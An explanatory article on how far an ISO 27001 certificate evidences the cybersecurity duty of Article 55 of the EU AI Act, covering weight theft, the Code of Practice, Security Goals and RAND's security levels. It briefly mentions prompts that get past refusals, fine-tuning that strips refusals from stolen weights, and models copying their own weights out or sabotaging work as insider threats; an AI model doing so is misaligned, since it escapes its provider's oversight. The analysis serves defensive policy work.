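# ISO 27001 certification as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 55 of the EU AI Act

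## What Article 55 requires and what ISO 27001 certifies

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets common rules for developing, selling and using AI in the EU. Most of them concern finished products, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of those products run on. Article 55, in that chapter, puts extra duties on companies whose models could do harm on a large scale. One of these duties is to keep the model secure.

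ISO/IEC 27001, usually shortened to ISO 27001, is an international standard for managing information security. It is almost two decades older than the AI Act and is not specific to any technology. Tens of thousands of organisations, including AI companies, hold a certificate against it, often because business customers ask for one. A company that lists its certificate on a web page for customers has not offered it to a regulator as evidence. Still, anyone who has to show or judge whether a model is secure will probably come across such a certificate at some point, and will need to know how strong it is as evidence of security.

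### Which models fall under Article 55

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under recital 97, which the European Commission cites in its FAQ, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a chat website is a system whose model is the trained network that produces its answers. A general-purpose AI model can handle a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's typical example is a large generative model for text, images, audio or video.

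The strictest class covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A "provider" here is the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the duties in this chapter. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the Code must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber use; and harmful manipulation.

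*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives two grounds for placing a model in this class. A model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on a processor) in total.

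A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations, four and a half times the threshold. CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the class. The threshold measures training computation, which is only a rough proxy for danger. The Act therefore allows a provider to argue that its model is an exception, and allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

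### Why stolen weights matter

All that computation produces a set of files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Someone who steals these files gets the model without the training run, which for a model of this size takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

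Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on rented hardware. The provider's content filters, monitoring for suspicious use and ability to close accounts are separate from the weights, so they don't apply to the copy. The copy does keep the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training removes those refusals. If the provider later discovers a weakness, it can fix its own service but not a copy on someone else's machine.

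This is the reason for treating security as a safety duty as well as a commercial concern. A provider may have tested its model with great care and built good safeguards around it, and the results of that work do not hold for the copy in the thief's hands. (Once a provider has published its weights for anyone to download, there is little left to steal. The problem is mainly one of closed-weight models, and of any model before its release.)

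### The duty and recital 115

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* introduces them as additions to the duties in Articles 53 and 54. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, and point (c) requires them to track and report serious incidents. Point (d), which is 22 words long in English, requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model", meaning the machines and buildings that house it.

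The recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, give somewhat more detail. Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends the protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes training, before any customer has used the model. It then lists what the protection should "duly consider".

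A hypothetical provider illustrates the list. It has 1,000 staff and an annual turnover of €2 billion. It used more than 10^25 operations to train a closed-weight model on a computing cluster that it leases from another company. It sells access through a chat product and an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model.

| Threat in recital 115 | What it could look like at the invented provider |
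|---|---|
| Accidental model leakage | An engineer copies the weights to a storage folder that outsiders can open |
| Unauthorised release | An employee puts the weights on a public website without approval |
| Circumvention of safety measures | A user finds prompts that get past the model's refusals |
| Cyberattack | An intruder breaks into the leased cluster through an unpatched server |
| Unauthorised access | A former contractor's login still works, and he uses it to run an unreleased version |
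| Model theft | A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service copies the weights |

The cases in the first two rows can happen without an outside attacker, so a provider that thinks of cybersecurity as keeping outsiders out would miss them. The third row is harder to classify. A user who talks a chatbot out of its refusals hasn't broken into any system, and it isn't obvious whether that case belongs under point (d) or under the duty to mitigate systemic risks in point (b). The recital does not settle this. Someone who gains access to the safeguards' code and disables them is a clearer case for point (d).

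The recital also names the assets to secure, which are model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The weights are the obvious target for theft. Algorithms matter because a rival who learns the training methods can build a comparable model without copying the weights, and data sets matter because a person who can alter them can change what the model learns. The recital is loose about the means of protection. Securing these assets "could" help, through operational security measures, specific cybersecurity policies, "adequate technical and established solutions", and cyber and physical access controls. Information security departments ordinarily do much of this work, which is why ISO 27001 comes up.

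### No definition of "adequate", and no certificate

The Act does not define "adequate". The closest guidance is at the end of recital 115, where the measures are to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Protection that is adequate for a model of modest ability may therefore be inadequate for one that can help its user attack computer networks, and protection that was adequate last year may not be after an upgrade. A fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, which is a reason for such flexible wording, but it leaves a provider unable to tell from the law when it has done enough.

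Article 55 also does not require a certificate, whether for ISO 27001 or anything else, though certificates do have legal force elsewhere in the Act. Article 15 sets a separate cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems, a class that includes recruitment software and some medical devices. Under Article 42, such a system is presumed to meet that requirement if it holds a certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also treats high-risk systems as meeting Article 15 if they meet certain conditions in the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products. The legislators could have added a similar rule for Article 55(1)(d) when they amended the Act, but they did not.

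Article 55(2) gives providers a choice between a code of practice, a European harmonised standard and, in the law firm activeMind.legal's copy of the text, "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Providers might submit an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence under any of these routes, but none of them makes it sufficient.

### Dates, and the amendment of July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so older guidance is often wrong about when they apply. It did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the provisions that set when those articles apply. It did change Article 56, on codes of practice, and its recital 41 states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET had written a year earlier that they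 do.

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, its department for supervising these providers. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

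The deadline therefore depends on the release date. If the invented provider released its model in November 2025, it has had to provide adequate protection from the first day, and the AI Office can now act on a failure. If it released the same model in June 2025, it has until August 2027. The later deadline does not cover a new model released in the meantime, even if its weights are stored on the same cluster as the old one's. If the two models do share a cluster, the later deadline makes little practical difference.

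### What ISO 27001 contains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standard, whose current edition is ISO/IEC 27001:2022. It sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation manages its information security risks. "System" here doesn't mean software or an AI system in the Act's sense.

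The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation must meet all of them to claim conformity. They describe a cycle. The organisation studies its situation, including the legal and other demands on it, and sets the scope of the ISMS (clause 4). Top management adopts a policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation assesses its risks and plans how to treat them (clause 6), provides the people, skills and documents (clause 7), and carries out the plans (clause 8). It checks the results through measurement, internal audits and management reviews (clause 9) and corrects what has gone wrong (clause 10).

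The safeguards themselves, which the standard calls controls, are in Annex A. There are 93 of them in four groups:

- 37 organisational controls, such as rules for suppliers and plans for handling incidents
- 8 controls on people, such as background checks before hiring
- 14 physical controls, such as guarding the entrances to secure areas
- 34 technological controls, such as encryption, logging and limits on administrator accounts

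Each company chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment, so a certified company has not necessarily applied every control in Annex A. The company compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing necessary, then records which controls it applies and which it leaves out, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability. The controls are short and general, so two companies may both hold valid certificates even if one requires two people to approve every access to its most valuable files and the other requires only one. Annex A does not mention model weights, but a company can treat them as an information asset like any other.

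### Certification, attestation and self-declaration

ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates. Certification bodies, many of them commercial auditing firms, examine an organisation's ISMS and issue the certificate. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, but there is much less reason to trust them.

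In the vocabulary of standards, an attestation is any statement that something meets stated requirements, whoever makes it. A self-declaration is an attestation by an organisation about itself, such as a letter signed by the invented provider's head of security stating that no single employee can copy the weights. A certification is an attestation by an independent outside body, and an ISO 27001 certificate is one example. People often use "certified" and "attested" interchangeably, and American accountants add some confusion by using "attestation" for their own reports on a company's controls. The best known of these is SOC 2, which often appears beside ISO 27001 on the same web page. It contains an accounting firm's opinion and does not come with a certificate.

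The requirements behind a statement matter as much as who makes it, so a certificate is not always better evidence than a self-declaration, even though an outside body is harder to suspect of wishful thinking than the provider's own staff. The letter from the head of security is about the weights, but it has no independent confirmation. The certificate independently confirms only that the company runs an ISMS that meets clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 27001.

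### From the management system to the model

Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to protect a particular model and its physical infrastructure, whereas the certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, within a scope that the organisation set itself. The hypothetical provider's scope includes the API and the chat product, but the certificate does not name the leased cluster where the model was trained.

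Recital 115 ties the protection to systemic risk, so the relevant harm is harm to the public. Under ISO 27001, however, the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept. A provider might rate the theft of its weights as a serious but survivable business loss and protect them accordingly, in good faith and in conformity with the standard. Or it might treat Article 55 as one of the legal requirements it must identify under clause 4 and set its criteria with the public in mind, and its certificate would look the same.

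The certificate still has some value. A company that keeps track of its assets, withdraws the logins of people who leave and audits itself every year is less likely to leak its weights by accident than one that does not, and an outside auditor has checked that the certified company has a working process for such things. It remains unclear how much a certificate for a management system proves about the protection of a particular model.

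## Choosing a legal way to show compliance

Every provider of a model with systemic risk must protect it, but Article 55(2) gives providers some choice among three ways to prove that they do. These differ in what the provider has to show and in their legal effect, and the weight of an ISO 27001 certificate depends on which one the provider chooses.

| Route | Who can use it today | What the provider has to show | Legal effect |
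|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Any provider that signs it | That it carries out the Code's commitments | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody, because no such standard covers Article 55 | That it meets the standard | A presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Alternative adequate means | Any provider that uses neither of the above | How its own measures fulfil the duty | None until the Commission has assessed them |

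### Whether ISO 27001 gives a presumption of conformity

The strongest possible claim for the certificate is that it creates a presumption of conformity. Normally, a provider has to convince the AI Office that its protection is adequate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity. This would help providers a great deal because the Act does not define "adequate".

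Under the Act, harmonised standards and common specifications can create a presumption of compliance for general-purpose models. The Commission can adopt common specifications itself if the standards it has requested are late or unsatisfactory. ISO 27001 is an international standard, not a Commission text, so it could create the presumption only as a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must have published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the presumption applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers the obligation in question.

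A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission to the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), stating which legal requirements the standard should cover. Their committees draft and publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so readers can see which requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

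ISO 27001 has not gone through these steps for the AI Act. The "EN" in the title of the version sold in Europe, EN ISO/IEC 27001, means only that it is a European standard. The European standards organisations adopted the international standard in full, under agreements with their international counterparts. A harmonised standard also needs a request from the Commission and a reference in the Official Journal. ISO's term "harmonized structure" refers to the common chapter layout of its management standards and is unrelated to harmonisation under EU law.

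Even if the Commission published a reference to EN ISO/IEC 27001 for Article 55(1)(d), the presumption would depend on conformity with the standard, and the invented provider's certificate is evidence of that only within its scope, which excludes the leased cluster. The wording also fits awkwardly, since Article 40 refers to models that conform to a standard, while ISO 27001 sets requirements for organisations. This may not rule out the presumption, because the Commission has requested a harmonised standard on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, which is also about organisations.

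### No harmonised standard for Article 55

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. It has done so for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. The whole request concerns high-risk AI systems, and its cybersecurity item supports Article 15, not Article 55.

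Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models in order to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. This is one journalist's report from November 2025, and the date could change. For now, no provider can use such standards to show compliance, whatever certificates it holds. Common specifications are not available yet either, because the Commission may adopt them only after it has requested standards.

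The 2025 request gives some idea of how the Commission might treat ISO 27001 if it considered the standard. Harmonised standards may build on ISO or IEC standards only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations. The Commission has already applied this test to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new one. ISO 27001 is open to a similar objection because it lets a company decide which risks are acceptable.

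### The rule for high-risk systems

The other likely source of the idea that a security certificate creates a presumption of compliance is Article 42, which applies to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the certificate must come from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, and a reference to the scheme must be published in the Official Journal. The system is then presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that the certificate covers them.

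If a model provider also sells a recruitment tool built on its model, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity certification scheme could give the tool a presumption of compliance with Article 15. It would not give the underlying model a presumption of compliance with Article 55. The provider's ISO 27001 certificate would not create a presumption for either, because ISO 27001 is an international standard and not an EU scheme.

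### What signing the Code achieves

No harmonised standard is available, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main way to show compliance. Independent experts wrote it, and on 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for this purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) among the subjects the Code addresses.

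In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls adherence to such a code a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". For signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. It may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. These are practical advantages, but they fall well short of a presumption of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still failed to protect its model adequately. It is too early to know how likely that is, since the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

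The guidelines are out of date on one point. They mention that the Commission may approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give the code general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power. In the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026), recital 41 explains that approval of this kind is not strictly necessary because codes have only limited legal effect. The amended Article 56(6) instead requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish its assessment. (The recital says that providers may rely on codes under "Article 54(2)", which is about authorised representatives. It presumably means Article 55(2).)

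A signatory to the Code must do much more than hold a certificate. It must write a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Once the model is on the market, it must review the Framework at least every 12 months. It must also set a Security Goal, take the measures needed to meet it, and describe those measures in a Model Report. The Code lets smaller companies comply in a simplified way, but the hypothetical provider is too large to qualify.

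### How the Code treats outside standards

Recital (d) of the Code is the best textual support for using ISO 27001 on this route. Under it, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the chapter's provisions. The recital names no standard, and reliance depends on coverage, so a signatory has to argue provision by provision that ISO 27001 applies.

Suppose a provision requires strong controls on staff logins, and a hypothetical provider's certified ISMS includes such controls for the engineers who run its API. The audit is fair evidence of compliance for those engineers. The provider needs other evidence for the engineers who work on its training cluster, even if they use the same login system, because the certificate does not name the cluster. If the provision demands more than the control the auditor examined, the certificate is evidence of compliance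 with only part of the provision.

Another route is Recital (f), under which alternative means deserve recognition if a provider can demonstrate equal or better security outcomes with greater efficiency. A provider could try to use ISO 27001 this way, but the provider would have to demonstrate those outcomes, and a certificate for a management system is weak evidence of how well the weights are protected against a particular attack.

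### ISO 27001 and SL3 in the drafts

Earlier versions of the Code were more specific. The second draft, of December 2024, attached key performance indicators to the measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed these indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. It had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk, while the final Code has 12 in all.

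The third draft listed ISO 27001 as one of several examples of up-to-date technical standards for general cybersecurity practice, but set SL3 as the minimum target. SL3 comes from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and describes protection that can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A signatory could therefore have held an ISO 27001 certificate under that draft and still missed the target.

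The final security provisions name neither ISO 27001 nor SL3. Each signatory now defines its own Security Goal, and Appendix 4 lists security objectives with a measure for each. Even the draft that named ISO 27001 did not treat it as sufficient. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing, however plausibly, that the drafters dropped the standard only to avoid tying the Code to standards that change, and that recital (d) still allows it. The loss of SL3 probably matters more, because with a fixed minimum, a signatory and the AI Office would at least have known which attackers to argue about.

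### Who has signed

In September 2026, the signatory list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 companies that had signed the Code as a whole, and one that had signed a single chapter. Among the better-known developers, the position was as follows:

- **Signed, including the Safety and Security chapter:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI
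- **Signed the Safety and Security chapter only:** xAI
- **Not on the list:** Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a total of 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, so the list has since shrunk slightly. Meta had already announced that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

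Being on the list of signatories is weak evidence of a company's security. Some signatories are small and may have no model in the strictest class, and the Commission lets providers without such a model sign the chapter voluntarily. The list also doesn't show how well a company carries out its commitments. xAI can use the Code to show that it protects its models, but it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, because a provider that opts out of a chapter loses its benefits.

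A provider that stayed out in 2025 can still change its mind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code sets no deadline.

### Alternative means and the gap analysis

The Code is voluntary, so a provider doesn't breach the Act by not signing it. A provider that doesn't sign must instead show by "alternative adequate means" that it fulfils the same duty. Providers would be most tempted to rely on ISO 27001 in this case, since nothing in the Act limits what they may submit.

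In its guidelines, the Commission expects a provider that has not signed a code of practice to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. This is only an example, so the provider could use another method. But the AI Office will want to know how the provider's protection compares with what signatories do, which a gap analysis shows directly.

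One entry for the invented provider might cover the Code's measure calling for a register of all the devices and places that hold the weights. The provider submits the inventory of information assets it already keeps as part of its certified ISMS. The inventory lists the servers behind the API, but not the storage on the leased cluster, where the original weights and several earlier versions are still on disk. The entry should therefore record a partial match and a gap. The provider can close the gap by extending the inventory, or explain how else it keeps track of those copies. If it writes only "ISO 27001 certified" in that row, the entry won't show whether the inventory meets the measure.

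Non-signatories can also expect more work afterwards. The guidelines warn of more requests for information and for access to evaluate the model throughout its lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about how these providers comply. So a company that avoids the Code to save effort may well not save any. The better reason for not signing is that the provider thinks some measure in the Code is unnecessary for its model, and would rather argue about what "adequate" means than commit to the measure.

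Under the guidelines, when the AI Office assesses compliance, including on cybersecurity, it "may take into account" whether the provider has implemented relevant technical standards. This matters to a certificate holder on either route, because the passage lists harmonised standards first but is not limited to them. The legal effect of ISO 27001 under Article 55 is probably best described as something the AI Office may consider, deciding for itself how relevant it is.

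### ISO 27001 under NIS2

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers, provides an example of a closer legal link to ISO 27001. In 2024 the Commission adopted detailed security requirements under NIS2 for cloud services, data centres and several other kinds of digital company (Implementing Regulation 2024/2690). The regulation's recitals cite ISO/IEC 27001 as one of the standards behind these requirements. A company with a well-run ISMS will therefore recognise many of them, but the regulation does not treat a certificate as proof of compliance.

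Belgium went further when it put NIS2 into national law. An ISO 27001 certificate with the right scope, or a certificate under the Belgian CyberFundamentals framework, can give an organisation there a presumption of conformity. The presumption is rebuttable, and the authorities can still inspect. A law can therefore give ISO 27001 this effect, but the AI Act doesn't do so for Article 55.

The difference makes some sense. NIS2 requires an organisation to manage the security of its networks and services, which is close to what ISO 27001 certifies, while Article 55 requires a provider to protect a specific model from people who want to steal or misuse it. A provider may be subject to both laws, for instance if its API counts as a cloud service, and the company that leases out the cluster very probably falls under NIS2 itself. Evidence from NIS2 work can be useful in either case, but a Belgian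 presumption under NIS2 would not apply to Article 55.

### A decision sequence for a certificate holder

The invented provider has its certificate and wants to know what to do with it. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Look for a harmonised standard.** The provider checks whether the Official Journal contains a reference to a standard for Article 55(1)(d), and whether the Commission has adopted common specifications instead. At present it will find neither, so it claims no presumption of conformity. It should repeat the check from time to time, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

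2. **Decide whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter.** If the provider can accept the Code's commitments, signing is probably the easier course, as it would have to compare itself with the Code anyway. If it objects to particular measures, it should write down which ones and why before it declines, since the AI Office is likely to ask.

3. **Compare the certificate's scope with the places where the model is.** Anything outside the scope, such as the training cluster, the backups and any research copies of the weights, needs evidence of its own, or the provider has to extend the scope at its next audit.

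4. **Match the certified controls to the Code's measures.** A signatory does this to rely on recital (d), and a non-signatory does it as part of the gap analysis. The work is much the same. Each match should identify the control, the systems to which it applies and the auditor's evidence, and the provider should leave a row open where it has no match.

5. **Describe the certificate accurately.** The provider can tell the AI Office that an accredited body has certified its ISMS for the API and chat product, and that it asks the Office to take this into account. It should not write that the certificate demonstrates compliance with Article 55.

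6. **Fill the open rows.** Some will need only a document that already exists. Others will need new safeguards, and how strong these have to be depends on who might try to take the weights.

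## Deciding which attackers the model must be protected against

The invented provider has to decide which attackers to keep out before it can fill the open rows in its comparison with the Code. Safeguards that stop a former contractor with an old password may not stop a foreign intelligence service. ISO 27001 leaves this decision to the organisation, and the certificate does not record it. The Code requires signatories to write the decision down as a Security Goal, unless their model is exempt from the Code's security commitment.

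### Models outside the security commitment

Commitment 6 of the Code contains the security duties. The text by Samwald and colleagues exempts a model from them if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The likely reason is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

The commitment does not include a test for "inferior". Suppose the invented provider's model is behind a downloadable model at programming and mathematics but ahead of it in virology. Its average score is lower, but someone who wanted help with a pathogen would still prefer a stolen copy of it. Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories interpret its measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the safer reading is that the downloadable model must be ahead in every capability that matters for such risks. The wording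 also requires a single model that is ahead, so being behind one model in virology and another in hacking is probably not enough to count as inferior.

A closed model can become exempt when a better open-weight model comes out. The provider should then keep a dated record of the comparison between the two models. Relaxing the protection of the cluster would be unwise, because the provider's next model will probably be on the same machines.

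The commitment ends for a model once its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Article 55 contains neither this end point nor the exemption, so point (d) still applies to an exempt model. A signatory can argue that little protection is "adequate" for an exempt model when theft would add little danger. This is a good argument about theft, but it doesn't cover an intruder who alters the model that customers are using.

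Article 55 also applies to open-weight providers. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but the European Commission noted in the third draft that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. An open-weight provider must therefore protect its weights like any other provider until it publishes them. After that, as De Gregorio argued in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), access controls, protected hardware and monitoring become largely irrelevant. Point (d) then presumably covers only the security of the provider's own service and of the official download, which an attacker could replace with an altered file.

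The case is harder when a provider publishes one version of a model and keeps a stronger one private. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything the provider develops from the same large training run as one model. A provider could therefore argue that publishing the weaker version ended its duty to protect either one. This would leave the more dangerous version unprotected, which is hard to reconcile with recital (i). A careful provider would keep protecting any version whose weights it has not published.

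A provider that has not signed the Code cannot rely on the exemption, but it can make the same argument in its gap analysis and attach the comparison of capabilities. DeepSeek, which has published the weights of several models, would be in this position if one of them had systemic risk.

### What a Security Goal must contain

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a goal that specifies the "threat actors" its security measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The signatory must also take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

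The measure does not mention states, but they are the obvious candidates for "other expected threat actors". A provider that leaves them out needs a reason for not expecting them. The measure also doesn't specify how capable the outsiders are. A teenager with a downloaded hacking tool and an extortion gang with dozens of members are both non-state outsiders, so a security goal can name all the required groups and still commit the provider to very little protection.

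Appendix 4 extends the term "insiders" beyond employees to models that copy their own weights out of the provider's systems or sabotage its work. A provider that uses its model to write and run code on the training cluster has in effect given the model an employee's access, so the goal should cover that model too.

Because the goal must account for expected capabilities, one suited to today's model may already be too low. Signatories can base their forecast of capabilities on their Framework, in which they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far. If the invented provider expects such a model in nine months and needs twelve to prepare the cluster for stronger attackers, the cluster will be ready three months after the model even if work starts now.

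Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to stage its security measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities". In the first weeks of training, the invented provider's model may be less capable than models anyone can download, and lighter protection is reasonable. By the end of training, the weights are worth stealing even though no customer has used them yet, so waiting until launch to strengthen security is too late. Some measures are also hard to add partway through training. A provider can restrict logins in an afternoon, but it can't easily change a leased cluster's hardware.

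### RAND's attackers and security levels

A signatory has to describe its attackers precisely enough for others to judge its defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the best-known vocabulary for this. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with the security level a system needs to withstand it.

| Attacker category | Examples | Level needed |
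|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can carry out more than 100 times a year | SL4 |
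| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

RAND defines the categories by the resources behind an operation, not by the organisation running it, so one intelligence agency's routine operations can fall in OC4 and its priority operations in OC5. OC1 is roughly one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and OC5 is about a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion.

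The levels are cumulative, and none guarantees protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row. The claim for SL5 is weaker, since such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers in its row.

SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A signatory that states its goal only as "SL2" would therefore fail to name a group that Measure 6.1 of the Code requires it to name.

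### How RAND derived the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others came from national security agencies, the security industry and independent AI research, and two specialized in insider threats.

After setting the attacker categories, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, in nine groups. These range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They generally included a vector only if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They made exceptions if most of the experts who commented thought a vector was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

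The experts then helped to score how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for an average technology company with ordinary defences, and they represent a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. Finally, the researchers assigned security measures to levels, placing a measure against a particular vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. If a way of intercepting signals from a computer scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for at least one of the stronger categories. The researchers adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts, partly so that one failed safeguard would not expose the weights.

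This method lets a reader trace many of the measures to an attack that someone has carried out. But the levels also depend on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The scores also describe a single operation. If each of 20 independent attempts has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A provider that expects many attackers of the same kind therefore needs better protection than one that expects a single attempt.

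### Limits of the scale

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The levels set out which security measures are needed against which attackers, but someone else has to decide which attackers a given model must be protected against, and therefore how much security it needs.

They also cover only the theft or copying of weights. The scale excludes an intruder who alters the training data and a user who gets past the model's refusals, though recital 115 may cover them. The researchers thought their assessments might well underestimate the threat, since capable states use methods that others have not yet discovered. Most of their analysis of states assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A provider would find it harder to protect its weights if its own government used its powers against companies at home.

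Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. The report covers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the provider's internal use, a public API, and installation at another organisation. The invented provider's certificate applies to the API and the chat product, which belong to only one of these settings. Even excellent security there would not prevent the model's theft if a thief could take a copy from the training cluster.

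### Use and revision of the scale since 2024

The final Code no longer sets SL3 as a minimum, and Measure 7.3 doesn't require any particular level. But a signatory must describe in its Model Report how its security measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, and the measure gives RAND's report as the example. A signatory that doesn't use RAND's scale should therefore expect to explain what it used instead.

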